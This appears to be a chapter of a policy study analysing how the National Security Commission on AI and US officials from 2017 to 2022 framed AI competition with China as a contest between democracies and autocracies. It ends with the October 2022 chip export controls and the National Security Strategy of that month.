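The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Letter from CAIDP to the National Security Commission on AI* had specifically endorsed the item that moved up. The centre, which advocates for democratic rules on AI, had also welcomed the draft's frequent references to democratic values. Its letter may have had some influence, but the commissioners had settled the argument before they asked for comments. The political language had entered between the interim reports of November 2019 and October 2020, and the final edits only moved it closer to the front.

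### The meaning of a values competition

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work described two competitions. The first was over technology, and they wrote that the United States "must win" it against China, which they called a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. The second was over how people should use AI. They called China's domestic surveillance "a chilling precedent" and warned against assuming that technology would strengthen democracy. They mentioned extremism in the United States as well as authoritarianism abroad.

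A country could win one of these competitions and lose the other. The United States could build the best AI and let its police use it without limits, while Denmark could set an excellent example in governing AI without building much of it. The letter has no footnotes and little argument for treating the two competitions as one. The introduction to the draft has more argument, both for and against doing so.

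In one passage, the commissioners weaken the connection. "Technology itself does not possess an ideology", they wrote, and most or all governments would soon have surveillance tools. The main difference between states would then be how they used the technology and under what rules, more than its quality. If so, a lead of a few years in AI would have little effect on how Hungary or Kenya governs its citizens.

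In another passage, NSCAI supplied the missing connection with an argument about platforms:

1. A search engine, shop or social network with more users collects more data.
2. More data makes its algorithms better, which attracts more users.
3. In the end a few companies dominate.
4. If these are Chinese, Beijing can harvest foreign users' data and extend parts of its system of control abroad.

The first three steps describe a familiar pattern in the technology business. For the fourth, the commissioners cited an article on China's intelligence law to show that Chinese companies can't keep their data from the Chinese state. That is good support for a worry about spying but weaker support for one about other countries' governments, because those governments can still regulate foreign companies on their territory. Indonesia, for example, temporarily banned the Chinese video app TikTok over its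 content, as the 2019 presentation had noted.

The evidence for the race claim is of mixed quality. The commission cited the DigiChina translation of China's 2017 AI plan for the plan's dates, and the Global AI Index of Tortoise Media, a British news company, for the prediction that China could overtake the United States within a decade. It supported the statement that China was already a peer in some areas with a 2020 paper by the political scientist Graham Allison and the commission's own chair, Eric Schmidt.

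The commissioners supported the claim that AI has an affinity with autocracy by citing reporting on the surveillance and mass detention of Uighurs in Xinjiang, including leaked Chinese manuals. This is strong evidence of what one autocracy had done with the technology. They also cited Feldstein's 2019 index, which found that over half of advanced democracies used AI surveillance. They accepted that such systems could be lawful and useful, and saw the danger in states already "edging toward illiberal practices".

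### The authoritarian challenge in chapter 15

*A Favorable International Technology Order*, chapter 15 of NSCAI's final report, sets out the international side of the argument and divides the challenge from authoritarian states into five elements.

| Element | Claim it makes | Evidence cited in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Western technology firms lose market share | Race, in a commercial form | None |
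| China gains leverage over countries that use its technology | Race, and loosely stakes | Press article and congressional testimony on Chinese exports |
| Easy access to digital tools consolidates authoritarian rule | Affinity and stakes | The same article and testimony |
| Governments in weak democracies use the tools to undermine liberal values | Affinity and stakes | None specific to this point |
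| Democratic allies lose cohesion as a bloc that shapes standards | Coalition | CNAS commentary on Chinese networks and US military access |

The first element would be a problem for American companies even if China were a democracy. Japanese carmakers took a great deal of market share from American carmakers without threatening any country's political system. The second depends on how a government treats its customers, which may or may not be related to its form of rule. Only the middle of the list is about political systems in the sense Wright meant in 2018.

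The evidence is thinnest for the claim that Chinese technology exports strengthen autocracies. In a footnote, the commissioners wrote that Chinese firms had supplied surveillance and smart-city technology to hundreds of cities, "bolstering autocratic regimes". The sales are well documented, but a year earlier Greitens had found almost no rigorous research on whether they had that effect. Steven Feldstein, who gave the congressional testimony, had shown in his own count that regime type was a poor predictor of which governments used AI surveillance.

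The military concern cited for the fifth element is that American forces may be unable to operate safely in a country that builds its networks with Chinese equipment. This is a serious reason for allies to coordinate, and it applies whether or not the host country is a democracy.

### AI and civil liberties at home

Chapter 8 is the part of the final report where the commissioners applied the values competition to their own country. In NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values*, they wrote that a democracy must accompany any new power of the state with "wise restraints", and named several ways in which AI strains existing law:

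- Agencies can combine scraps of information into a "mosaic" of a person's movements and habits.
- Private companies hold much of the data, and courts had not settled when officials may obtain it from them.
- An opaque system may recommend a search or an arrest without anyone being able to trace why.
- Some face-recognition systems made more mistakes with women and people of color than with white men.

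These problems with AI arise under a democratic government, which implies that AI strengthens any state that uses it. The commissioners' version of the affinity claim is therefore conditional. It holds that AI helps autocrats more because courts, legislatures and a free press don't constrain them, and that a democracy would lose its advantage if those checks failed. The chapter cites a federal study and an academic study of face-recognition errors, so its evidence is more specific than the evidence for the exports of authoritarianism.

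The commission recommended procedural remedies. It wanted agencies to publish more about how they use AI, test systems for privacy and fairness, audit them with AI tools, and give people harmed by a wrong decision a way to challenge it. It also wanted a task force to study gaps in the law. Some commissioners joined members of the federal privacy oversight board to argue for the task force in *Caution ahead*, published in The Hill. They declined to draw "all of the lines" themselves, and they insisted that intelligence, border and police agencies keep the ability to develop and use AI. Their only comment on face recognition was that the technology might be outpacing the rules.

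Defense One (2021) pointed out that the United States had no national privacy law. Congress was still debating whether to let individuals sue and whether federal rules should override state rules. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey backed a moratorium on government use of face recognition, while the Department of Homeland Security was planning to collect biometric data from all non-citizens passing through ports. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (2021) told the commission that the United States was the only democratic nation without a comprehensive privacy law.

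The gap also made a coalition harder to build. According to EPIC's *Report Raises New Concerns About Privacy Safeguards for US AI Deployment*, the commission's earlier report had criticised Europe's "privacy-first approach" and called the EU's data protection law a significant obstacle to common standards. European governments would be the largest group in any bloc of democracies, so a list of shared values that left out their best-known technology law would need revision.

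### Robert Work in April 2021

Work stated the framing bluntly at a Pentagon news conference a month after the final report came out. Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) records him as saying that the contest was "as much a values competition as it is a technological competition". He said that authoritarian regimes would use technology that reflects how they govern, and that China wanted AI to watch its population, suppress minorities and trample on civil liberties.

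Work, who in 2015 had treated authoritarian government as a military handicap, now presented it as a political danger. His example was Huawei's 5G equipment, which he said allowed a country that bought it to "essentially surveil" its people. The example shows how a supplier of telephone networks might help a government watch its citizens, but it has little bearing on who leads in AI.

Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spent most of his opening statement on budgets and organisation, then spoke of "a point of competition between autocracies and democracies". He said China's leaders counted the efficiency of autocratic rule as an advantage, and he repeated a forecast that AI could add up to 26% to China's GDP and up to 15% to that of the United States. But Groen thought the United States had the best AI research and an advantage in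 its universities and small companies, so he accepted only part of the idea that autocracy helps a country build AI.

### What the commission asked for

The largest sums in the report would have followed from the race claim alone. Four commissioners listed them for Congress in March 2021. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) asked it to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Five doublings imply a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. Work told the Pentagon press corps that the Defense Department should spend about $8 billion a year on AI research. Added to the $32 billion, this makes the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment" in their letter. They foresaw hundreds of billions in federal spending over the following years.

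The commissioners wanted perhaps $35 billion in federal investment and incentives for microchips, to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China. A generation is one step in the industry's progress toward smaller and faster circuits. They proposed to widen the gap by building factories in the United States and coordinating with allies on export controls for the machines that make advanced chips. Their main concern was supply, because a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from the Chinese coast, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. A blockade would endanger that supply just as much if China were a democracy.

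Schmidt and Work appealed to precedent as well as fear. They noted that President Eisenhower, a fiscal conservative, had spent $10 billion on the interstate highways in 1956, which they put at $96 billion in modern money. They also asked for a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, a national academy to train government technologists and easier immigration for skilled workers. Schmidt had wanted most of these reforms in 2017, when he argued for them on the grounds that China had published a timetable.

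The contest between political systems most shaped the commission's recommendations on foreign policy. Chapter 15 of its final report proposes an Emerging Technology Coalition, whose members would agree on technical standards, share data, align export controls and investment screening, and jointly oppose censorship and illiberal uses of surveillance. Under the coalition, an International Digital Democracy Initiative would coordinate foreign aid so that poorer countries could buy digital systems that respect privacy and human rights. A joint research institute in the United States would bring allied scientists together.

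Of the commission's recommendations, the initiative best fits the evidence on exports. The Philippine purchase suggests that a government may choose a Chinese system to address crime and because a loan is available. A cheaper loan for a better system could change such a decision, even if the buyer had no interest in ideology. The commissioners cited a forecast that global investment in telecommunications would fall about $1 trillion short of what was needed over roughly twenty years. They left the cost of the initiative to later appropriations.

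The commissioners also left the coalition's membership vague. Chapter 15 mostly refers to "like-minded" countries and "allies and partners", while the draft's introduction calls for a coalition of democracies. An ally with a poor record on elections might fit the first description but not the second. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners complained that Washington had led no lasting coalition to create democratic alternatives. By then, Congress had adopted some of their earlier recommendations in its annual defence bill, but mainly those that required action only by American agencies.

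### Secrecy and the lawsuit

EPIC sued the commission in September 2019 to open its records and meetings to the public. It objected that the commissioners had drafted their first interim report almost entirely in secret. According to EPIC (2020), they had held more than 200 closed meetings with technology firms, defence contractors and others. A federal court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission, which is how the presentation on Chinese technology became public.

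NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report states that the commission held five public plenary meetings, released more than 2,500 pages of material and posted 700 pages of drafts for comment. Schmidt and colleagues told Congress that they had "operated in a transparent manner". In a submission to the commission, safety groups including the Future of Life Institute (2020) urged it to take up pandemic preparedness in its main work.

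Both accounts can be accurate, since much of the openness came after the suit. A commission that discusses weapons and intelligence has good reason to close some of its meetings, but secrecy is harder to justify for the argument about values. Human rights researchers and foreign governments know a good deal about whether AI helps autocrats and whether democracies should form a bloc, and the answers don't depend on classified facts about weapons.

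### Commercial interests

Critics also asked who would profit from the commission's recommendations, which included more federal money for AI, a national research infrastructure built partly on cloud computing, and faster government purchases of commercial AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle could expect to sell much of the technology. In late 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. It found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules.

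The Guardian's *Fear itself is the real threat to democracy* (2021), a column published the week the report came out, found "pathological anxiety about China" throughout it. The columnist mocked the commissioners' assurance that America could out-innovate anyone on a level playing field, which they had followed with a warning that China's approach endangered American leadership.

The usual reply is that people who understand AI tend to work for companies that sell it. Congress could have appointed fifteen professors, but they would have known less about running a data centre. The members were also nominees of both parties, and they wanted public computing resources to help universities and small firms compete with the giants. (The giants might well have supplied those resources.)

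Although the commissioners had an interest in their conclusions, China was using AI for repression, and the world did depend on Taiwan for its most advanced chips. The conflicts of interest affect how much to trust the commissioners' judgment where evidence was lacking, and the evidence was thinnest for the stakes claim. A contest between political systems is also a better reason to spend public money than a contest between cloud providers. Schmidt's grant to CNAS was ordinary philanthropy, but it meant that the chair of a federal commission was helping to fund outside support for an idea the commission was about to recommend.

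### The remarks on surveillance

EPIC published the May 2019 presentation under a headline that quoted its phrases about mass surveillance and "streets carpeted with cameras". The slides described such streets as "good infrastructure for smart cities as well". The commission's final report in 2021 strongly condemned Chinese surveillance, which makes the remarks look hypocritical, as if someone at the commission had admired that surveillance in 2019.

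The slides are less damning in context. A "killer application" is a product that persuades customers to buy a new technology, and the passage was about where Chinese companies earned their first revenue. EPIC acknowledged that the same document warned of draconian consequences. Since nobody knows who wrote the slides, or for whom, they are poor evidence of what the commission's fifteen members believed.

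Even so, they show some envy of China. They described American medical AI projects as "mired" in privacy compliance and drug regulation, while Chinese officials could clear such barriers quickly. If privacy rules slow down a country that must win, somebody will propose relaxing them. A race claim can therefore work against the values that the stakes claim is supposed to protect. In chapter 8, the commissioners tried to prevent this by arguing that agencies could not use AI at all without public trust, which required safeguards.

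### Limits on the contest with China

The commissioners wanted targeted controls on technologies critical to national security rather than a complete technological break with China. In the draft's introduction they wrote, "We do not seek a fragmented digital world", and called it "counterproductive" to cut technological links with China that help American firms and basic science. They said the United States and China shared researchers, supply chains and investors, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union during the space race.

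Some of those controls were fairly strict. The commissioners proposed a special review of visa applications from advanced students and researchers with ties to foreign military and intelligence institutions, and a ban on entry for those who hid such ties. They wanted the United States to attract and keep other foreign scientists.

VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted that the commission also called for a regular high-level dialogue with China on emerging technology, where the two countries would look for ways to cooperate on problems such as climate change and could raise complaints about each other's conduct. The commissioners wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither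 feasible nor in America's interest at the time, but called for talks with competitors on how AI might make a crisis more dangerous.

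## US policy before and after the commission's report, 2017–2022

The commission published its final report on 1 March 2021, six weeks after Joe Biden became president. By the end of that month, Biden was telling reporters about a contest between democracies and autocracies. However, most of this language had appeared in official texts before the commission used it, and some of it is older than the commission.

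### The strategies of 2017 and 2018

The National Security Strategy that President Trump released in December 2017 listed three sets of challengers: China and Russia, Iran and North Korea, and transnational groups such as jihadist terrorists (White House, 2017). It described the rivalry with all of them as a political one between "those who favor repressive systems and those who favor free societies". This category was broader than autocracy, since it included al-Qaeda as well as the Chinese government. Nicholas Wright's article on digital authoritarianism appeared seven months later.

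The strategy mentions AI in two places. The economic chapter lists it with gene editing and nanotechnology among the technologies in which the United States should keep its advantage. In a passage on propaganda in the chapter on military power and diplomacy, the White House wrote that China used AI "to rate the loyalty of its citizens" and gave out jobs accordingly. This is an early official version of the affinity claim, and Shazeda Ahmed's fieldwork on social credit later cast doubt on it.

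The White House also wrote that China "spreads features of its authoritarian system", including surveillance, which is the stakes claim without AI. It invited other countries to join a "community of like-minded democratic states", while promising not to impose American values on anyone. The document therefore contains all the parts of the framing, but it does not connect the lead in AI to how people in other countries would be governed.

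In the same strategy, the White House gave up the old hope that bringing China into the international order would liberalise it. That made China's political system matter more to planners, because if China was not going to become a democracy, the rivalry might last as long as the regime.

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) followed in January. It said that China and Russia "want to shape a world consistent with their authoritarian model", and explained this as gaining a veto over other nations' economic, diplomatic and security decisions. Such a veto is power over foreign governments rather than a way of governing people, and democracies have wanted it too, as the United States has in several Caribbean countries.

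The 2018 National Defense Strategy listed AI, along with big data and autonomy, among eight technologies that the Defense Department expected to decide future wars. Its claim about a technology race was cautious. It said that much of the technology would come from private companies, so rivals would get it as well. Robert Work had said the same in 2015.

In October 2018, Vice President Mike Pence drew a closer link between technology and China's political system. In *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, a speech at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Pence (2018) said that Beijing meant to control 90% of the world's most advanced industries, including AI. He attributed this goal to Made in China 2025, an older manufacturing plan, and did not mention the 2017 AI plan. He said China had built "an unparalleled surveillance state", often with American technology, and he linked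 repression at home to ambition abroad, saying that "a country that oppresses its own people rarely stops there."

That rule has exceptions. Burma's generals oppressed their own people for decades without trying to run another country. Rachel Esplin Odell made the same objection in the Joint Staff's essay collection, using China as her example. Pence's remedies were mostly economic, and the largest was tariffs on $250 billion of Chinese goods. He spoke of stronger bonds with nations that share American values but proposed no joint policy on AI.

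### Two AI documents in February 2019

The government's first major policy documents devoted to AI came out a day apart and differ considerably. On 11 February 2019 Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It begins with the race claim, that continued American leadership is "of paramount importance" to economic and national security. It then adds a second purpose, to shape AI's development worldwide in line with "our Nation's values, policies, and priorities".

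The order calls those values American rather than democratic. It mentions civil liberties and privacy alongside them several times, as things that agencies must protect at home. It names no rival countries, referring only to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", perhaps because the White House was negotiating a trade agreement with Beijing that month. Most of the order concerns research budgets, federal data, technical standards and training, and it leaves each agency to propose an "appropriate" amount of money.

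The Pentagon published a summary of its own AI strategy the next day. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) pointed out that the order did not mention China, while the strategy warned of a destabilising Chinese threat. The Department of Defense wrote that Chinese and Russian investments in military AI raised questions about human rights and endangered the "free and open international order".

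The 2018 defence strategy listed the consequences for the country if it failed to keep up: less influence, weaker cohesion among allies, lost markets, a lower standard of living and obsolete weapons. The department's AI strategy repeated most of that list, nearly word for word, as the consequences of failing to adopt AI, and added "growing challenges to societies that have been built upon individual freedoms".

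With that addition, the Pentagon had applied a version of the stakes claim to AI two years before the commission reported. The document does not explain how slow adoption by the American armed forces would reduce freedom in other countries. The reasoning may have been that a weaker military could not protect free countries, which is a reasonable worry but applies equally to other military technology, such as submarines.

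### Google, Project Maven and China

Officials also made the argument about political systems to American technology companies, most forcefully to Google. Robert Work had set up Project Maven in April 2017, shortly before he left the Pentagon, to sort drone video with software. Google signed a contract to supply AI tools for the project that September, and The Intercept (2018) and Gizmodo revealed the contract the following March. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter stating that "Google should not be in the business of war", and nearly a dozen resigned.

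On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) noted that the deal had been part of her push to sell cloud services to the government. Google did not rule out other military work. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, and cited them that autumn when it declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

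Meanwhile Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing and was developing Dragonfly, a search app that would comply with Chinese censorship. Pence had demanded in his Hudson speech that the company drop the app. Critics objected that Google was willing to work with the Chinese Communist Party despite its scruples about working with the Pentagon.

General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took up the complaint at a Senate hearing on 14 March 2019. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Defense Department while helping China. The acting defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, said he had not heard the word "refuse" but spoke of "a lack of willingness". According to the transcript in *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019), published by Hawley's office, Dunford first called Google's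 benefit to the Chinese military indirect, then said it was "more of a direct benefit". He said he had told people in industry that "we're the good guys", because the American system had allowed them to thrive.

A week later Dunford gave his reasons at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Defense One's *‘This is Not About Me and Google,’ Says Dunford* (2019) reports the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

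1. A company that does business in China will typically have to accept a Communist Party cell.
2. Its intellectual property will therefore find its way to the Chinese military, since there is no real difference between the party, the government and the army.
3. American AI work in China will therefore help the army, and will also help an authoritarian government control its own people.

He added that about 6% of Chinese people belonged to the party and that China would use technology to help that 6% control the other 94%. He gave the treatment of the Uighurs as an example.

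Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military and that it was working with the Defense Department on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Dunford on 27 March and talked with Trump. Trump, who had earlier tweeted that Google was helping China's military but not America's, now tweeted that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military".

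The weakest part of Dunford's argument is the inference that a party cell in a company leads to a transfer of technology. Elsa Kania told IEEE Spectrum that public sources held no definitive evidence that Google's work directly benefited the Chinese military. She thought the risk was real, though, because Google's current and potential partners included Tsinghua and Fudan universities, both committed to the Chinese government's policy of merging civilian and military research. But Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft also had research centres in China. Google may have attracted more anger than those companies because it had turned the Pentagon down.

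General Dunford and the employees who signed the letter were also arguing about different things. Dunford thought the important question was which political system a technology served, while the employees objected to what the software would do, whoever used it. An engineer could agree that the United States has by far the better government and still not want to help it identify people in drone footage.

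Google eventually moved towards Dunford's view. It told the Senate in July 2019 that it had ended Dragonfly. Fortune (2025) reported that Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. In the accompanying blog post, two Google executives wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development".

### Democratic values at the OECD and the G20

American officials were also negotiating a set of AI principles with other governments. These introduced the phrase "democratic values" without describing a contest between democracies and autocracies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the principles on 22 May 2019. Its 36 members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD, 2019).

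The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that everyone who builds or runs AI systems should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Its list of what this covers includes freedom, dignity, privacy, non-discrimination, fairness and labour rights, but does not mention elections. It also says that AI systems should be transparent, secure and accountable.

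None of this amounts to any of the framing's four claims. The principles set a standard for how to use AI, and Google or the Paris police could fail to meet it as easily as a ministry in Beijing. Countries outside the OECD were free to adopt them. The experts who prepared the draft held one of their four meetings in Dubai, which has no meaningful free elections.

The reference to democratic values did little to exclude anyone. Ministers from the G20, the group of the largest economies, met in Japan in June. Before the meeting, the Japan Times (2019) noted that China and Russia would attend and had not signed the OECD principles. The G20 (2019) then supported a version of the principles that kept the sentence on democratic values intact. China and Russia, which American strategists regarded as the chief threats to democracy, thus nominally accepted that AI should respect democratic values,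 as did Saudi Arabia.

Beijing's agreement can be read as proof that such statements are worthless, since it gave up nothing by agreeing, or as a sign that governments with opposed systems can at least agree on a list of good practices. Either way, in mid-2019 the term "democratic values" did not yet separate one bloc of countries from others.

### The Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada proposed an international body on responsible AI in 2018. The United States refused to join, but reversed that decision in May 2020. The Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) reported that American officials had apparently concluded that staying out would give China too much influence. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, said the partnership would help counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties.

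Here the Trump administration made the coalition claim, and gave the affinity claim as the reason for it, five months before the commission called for a coalition of democracies. The G7 science ministers launched the partnership at a meeting on COVID-19. IEEE-USA's summary of their declaration mentions both AI that reflects "shared democratic values" and an initial focus on recovering from the virus.

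Not all of the partnership's members fit the democratic language used to describe it. The founders announced in June included Singapore, which had been paired with China as an example of "pragmatic authoritarianism" in a slide deck that the commission released under court order. Singapore has good engineers and a government that takes AI rules seriously, and a partnership on responsible AI would have been weaker without it. A bloc that calls itself democratic has to decide whether to admit strong partners that are less democratic.

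### Biden and Sullivan in 2021

Biden adopted the general version of the framing at his first news conference as president, on 25 March 2021. Asked about China, he said the world was in "a battle between the utility of democracies in the 21st century and autocracies". He said Xi Jinping, like Putin, thought autocracy was the wave of the future. He also promised large investments in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, and said China was outspending the United States because it planned to own that future. He intended to invite an alliance of democracies to Washington.

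Biden thought people around the world were watching to see which system could build roads, vaccinate its citizens and pay for research. "We've got to prove democracy works," he said. He was not arguing that a Chinese lead in AI would spread China's system of government. On his view, a lead in AI matters mainly as evidence of what a democracy can do, as bridges and broadband do, so a democracy that led in AI while its government stopped functioning would still fail to prove that democracy works.

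The link to AI became explicit on 13 July, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke at the commission's summit on emerging technology. Sullivan described the digital revolution as three waves. In the first, people hoped that new technology would favour democracy and human rights. In the second, authoritarian governments learned to use it for their own purposes. He wanted the United States and its allies to bring about a third wave, in which technology worked for democracies again.

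Sullivan made all four claims, or came close to making them, in that speech, which he gave at the commission's own event. The speech is the best single piece of evidence that the commission influenced how the White House talked. But speakers tend to adopt their host's language, and Sullivan had already been using much of this language for two years.

### The technology council and the Summit for Democracy

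The administration needed other governments to agree to its next texts. The US–EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating rules on technology and trade, first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. Both sides said they intended to develop AI that respects human rights and shared democratic values. In an annex on AI, they expressed concern that authoritarian governments were "piloting social scoring systems" to control their populations on a large scale.

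The statement thus makes the affinity and coalition claims about AI, but not the race claim. Nobody named China, with which several European governments had valuable trade. The example was also an odd choice, given Ahmed's findings. Face recognition in Xinjiang would have been a stronger case.

The meeting was nearly postponed over a submarine deal. Two weeks earlier, Australia had cancelled an order for French submarines in favour of a deal with the United States and Britain, and France tried to have the council delayed. The dispute had nothing to do with autocracy, and all four countries were among the most obvious members of any democratic bloc on AI.

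Biden held his promised Summit for Democracy online on 9 and 10 December 2021 and invited about 110 governments. In the part most relevant to AI, the United States announced an initiative on export controls and human rights with Australia, Denmark and Norway. The four governments planned a voluntary code of conduct under which governments would consider human rights before licensing exports of surveillance technology. During the summit, the Treasury also barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, because of its role in the surveillance of Uighurs.

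These measures fit the evidence on surveillance better than most official statements about AI did, because they addressed particular tools and how buyers use them. They also applied to Western sellers, whose products Feldstein had found in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere.

The guest list was harder to defend, because Biden invited Iraq and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Freedom House rated "not free", but left out Singapore and Hungary, which it rated "partly free". Pakistan thanked the United States for its invitation but declined. Strategic convenience had clearly influenced the choices, as it would for any government with allies, but that made it harder to present the invited countries as one side of a contest between political systems.

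### Sullivan's change of goal

On 16 September 2022 Sullivan spoke at another summit on emerging technology, hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to carry on the commission's work. Sullivan announced a change in the purpose of American export controls. The United States had long tried to keep a "relative" advantage in certain technologies, staying only a couple of generations ahead on what he called a sliding scale. For technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, that was no longer enough, and "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

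The two goals call for different policies. Suppose American firms make chips two generations ahead of China's. Under the old standard, they may sell older chips to Chinese customers, and the limit on what they can sell rises as their own chips improve. China also improves, and the gap stays about the same. Under the new standard, no lead is large enough. The US government has reason to hold China's level down as well as raise its own, so keeping the limit fixed as technology advances serves its goal.

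This went further than the commission, which had wanted a lead of at least two generations. The goal Sullivan abandoned was very close to that benchmark, and the people who had written the benchmark were in his audience.

He made the full race claim, that certain technologies are so fundamental that a lead in them brings lasting power. The new goal of the largest possible lead does not depend on China being an autocracy. A planner could want the same lead over a democratic rival with a large enough army and doubtful enough intentions. Still, most Americans would probably find the policy hard to accept if the target were India, so China's political system may help explain why people tolerated the goal, even if it is not part of the reasoning.

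After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off Russia's supply of chips and other technology. Drawing on that experience, Sullivan told the summit that export controls could do more than prevent harm, and might wear down an adversary's forces over time.

### The chip controls of 7 October 2022

Three weeks later the Commerce Department put the new goal into law. Its rule restricted several things at once:

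- Advanced chips: exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that passed two thresholds, one for calculation and one for communication with other chips.
- Supercomputers: the rule covered a wide range of parts if they were going into a Chinese machine capable of 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second.
- Chip factories: it restricted American equipment for Chinese plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips beyond a set density.
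- People: American citizens and residents needed a licence to support production at such plants.

The controls also covered many chips made outside the United States with American technology or software. This mattered because Taiwanese factories made most of the chips in question.

The calculation threshold was 4,800, in units that multiply the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training AI at the time, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores

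312 × 16 = 4,992.

The communication threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, which the A100 exactly reached. A chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by making a chip that fell below one of them. Within weeks it was selling China the A800, which had the same processor but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The Commerce Department closed that gap a year later.

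### Military use, human rights and political system in the rule

The department justified the controls mainly on military grounds. It said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to improve the speed and accuracy of military planning. It also cited human rights, saying China used AI to monitor and track its citizens. It did not give China's form of government as a reason.

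The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists protecting human rights and promoting democracy among the foreign policy purposes that export controls may serve, so the Commerce Department could have cited them for the new chip category. The formal reasons it gave were regional stability and anti-terrorism, which are standard headings in export law.

The operative part of the rule also applies to a country, China, rather than to a system of government. In October 2022, buyers in non-democracies such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam could still import an A100 without the new licence. This was a large gap if the rule was meant to keep powerful AI away from autocracies, but if it was meant to slow China's military, the gap mattered only when someone sent the chips on to China.

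The rule also did not distinguish among Chinese uses. A hospital in Chengdu that wanted A100s to read scans needed the same licence as an army laboratory, and officials would refuse it by default. They justified this by citing Beijing's policy of merging civilian and military research. This argument is a stronger version of Dunford's about Google, because it rests on a published policy and not only on party cells.

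The Trump administration had earlier used human rights as the legal basis for trade restrictions. On 7 October 2019, three years to the day before the 2022 rule, it announced restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uighurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The organisations included regional police bureaus and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. Those restrictions targeted particular organisations for particular conduct, whereas the 2022 rule covered a whole country because of what chips could do.

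Sullivan was still giving mainly military reasons in October 2024. He told an audience at the National Defense University that the government had limited competitors' access to chips needed for frontier AI systems "with national security implications". He raised China's use of AI to repress its population separately, in a part of the speech on diplomacy, where he also said that China had co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations.

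### The October 2022 National Security Strategy

Biden's National Security Strategy came out on 12 October 2022, five days after the controls. It described the most pressing challenge as coming from "powers that layer authoritarian governance with a revisionist foreign policy". That description requires both traits, so an autocracy without a revisionist foreign policy would not qualify. The strategy also said that many non-democracies behaved acceptably and that the United States would work with them.

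This contest was narrower than the one Biden had described in March 2021. The war in Ukraine is a likely reason, because Washington wanted help against Russia from every government it could persuade, including several oil-producing monarchies. The White House fact sheet *The Biden-Harris Administration’s National Security Strategy* lists the aims as out-competing "strategic competitors", tackling shared problems and shaping "the rules of the road".

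The 2022 National Security Strategy was closer to the commission on technology. It called technology central to geopolitical competition and to the future of American democracy, and promised to stand against digital authoritarianism.

### What changed after March 2021

The table shows which claims appear in each text. "AI" means the claim is about AI, and "general" means it is about technology or the rivalry as a whole. A dash means the claim is absent or too faint to count.

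| Text | Race | Affinity | Stakes | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy, December 2017 | General | AI | General | General |
| National Defense Strategy, January 2018 | General | – | General | – |
| Pence, October 2018 | AI | General | General | General |
| Executive order, February 2019 | AI | – | AI, faintly | – |
| Pentagon AI strategy, February 2019 | AI | AI, faintly | AI | – |
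| OECD principles, May 2019 | – | – | – | – |
| Global Partnership on AI, May 2020 | – | AI | – | AI |
| Biden, March 2021 | AI | – | General | General |
| Sullivan, July 2021 | AI | General | AI | AI |
| US–EU council, September 2021 | – | AI | – | AI |
| Summit for Democracy, December 2021 | – | General | – | General |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | AI | AI | – | – |
| National Security Strategy, October 2022 | General | General | General | General |

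Each of the four claims had already appeared in some form in official statements about AI before the commission's final report. In 2021, the president and the national security adviser began repeating them in combination, and new forums made democracy either a condition of membership or their stated purpose.

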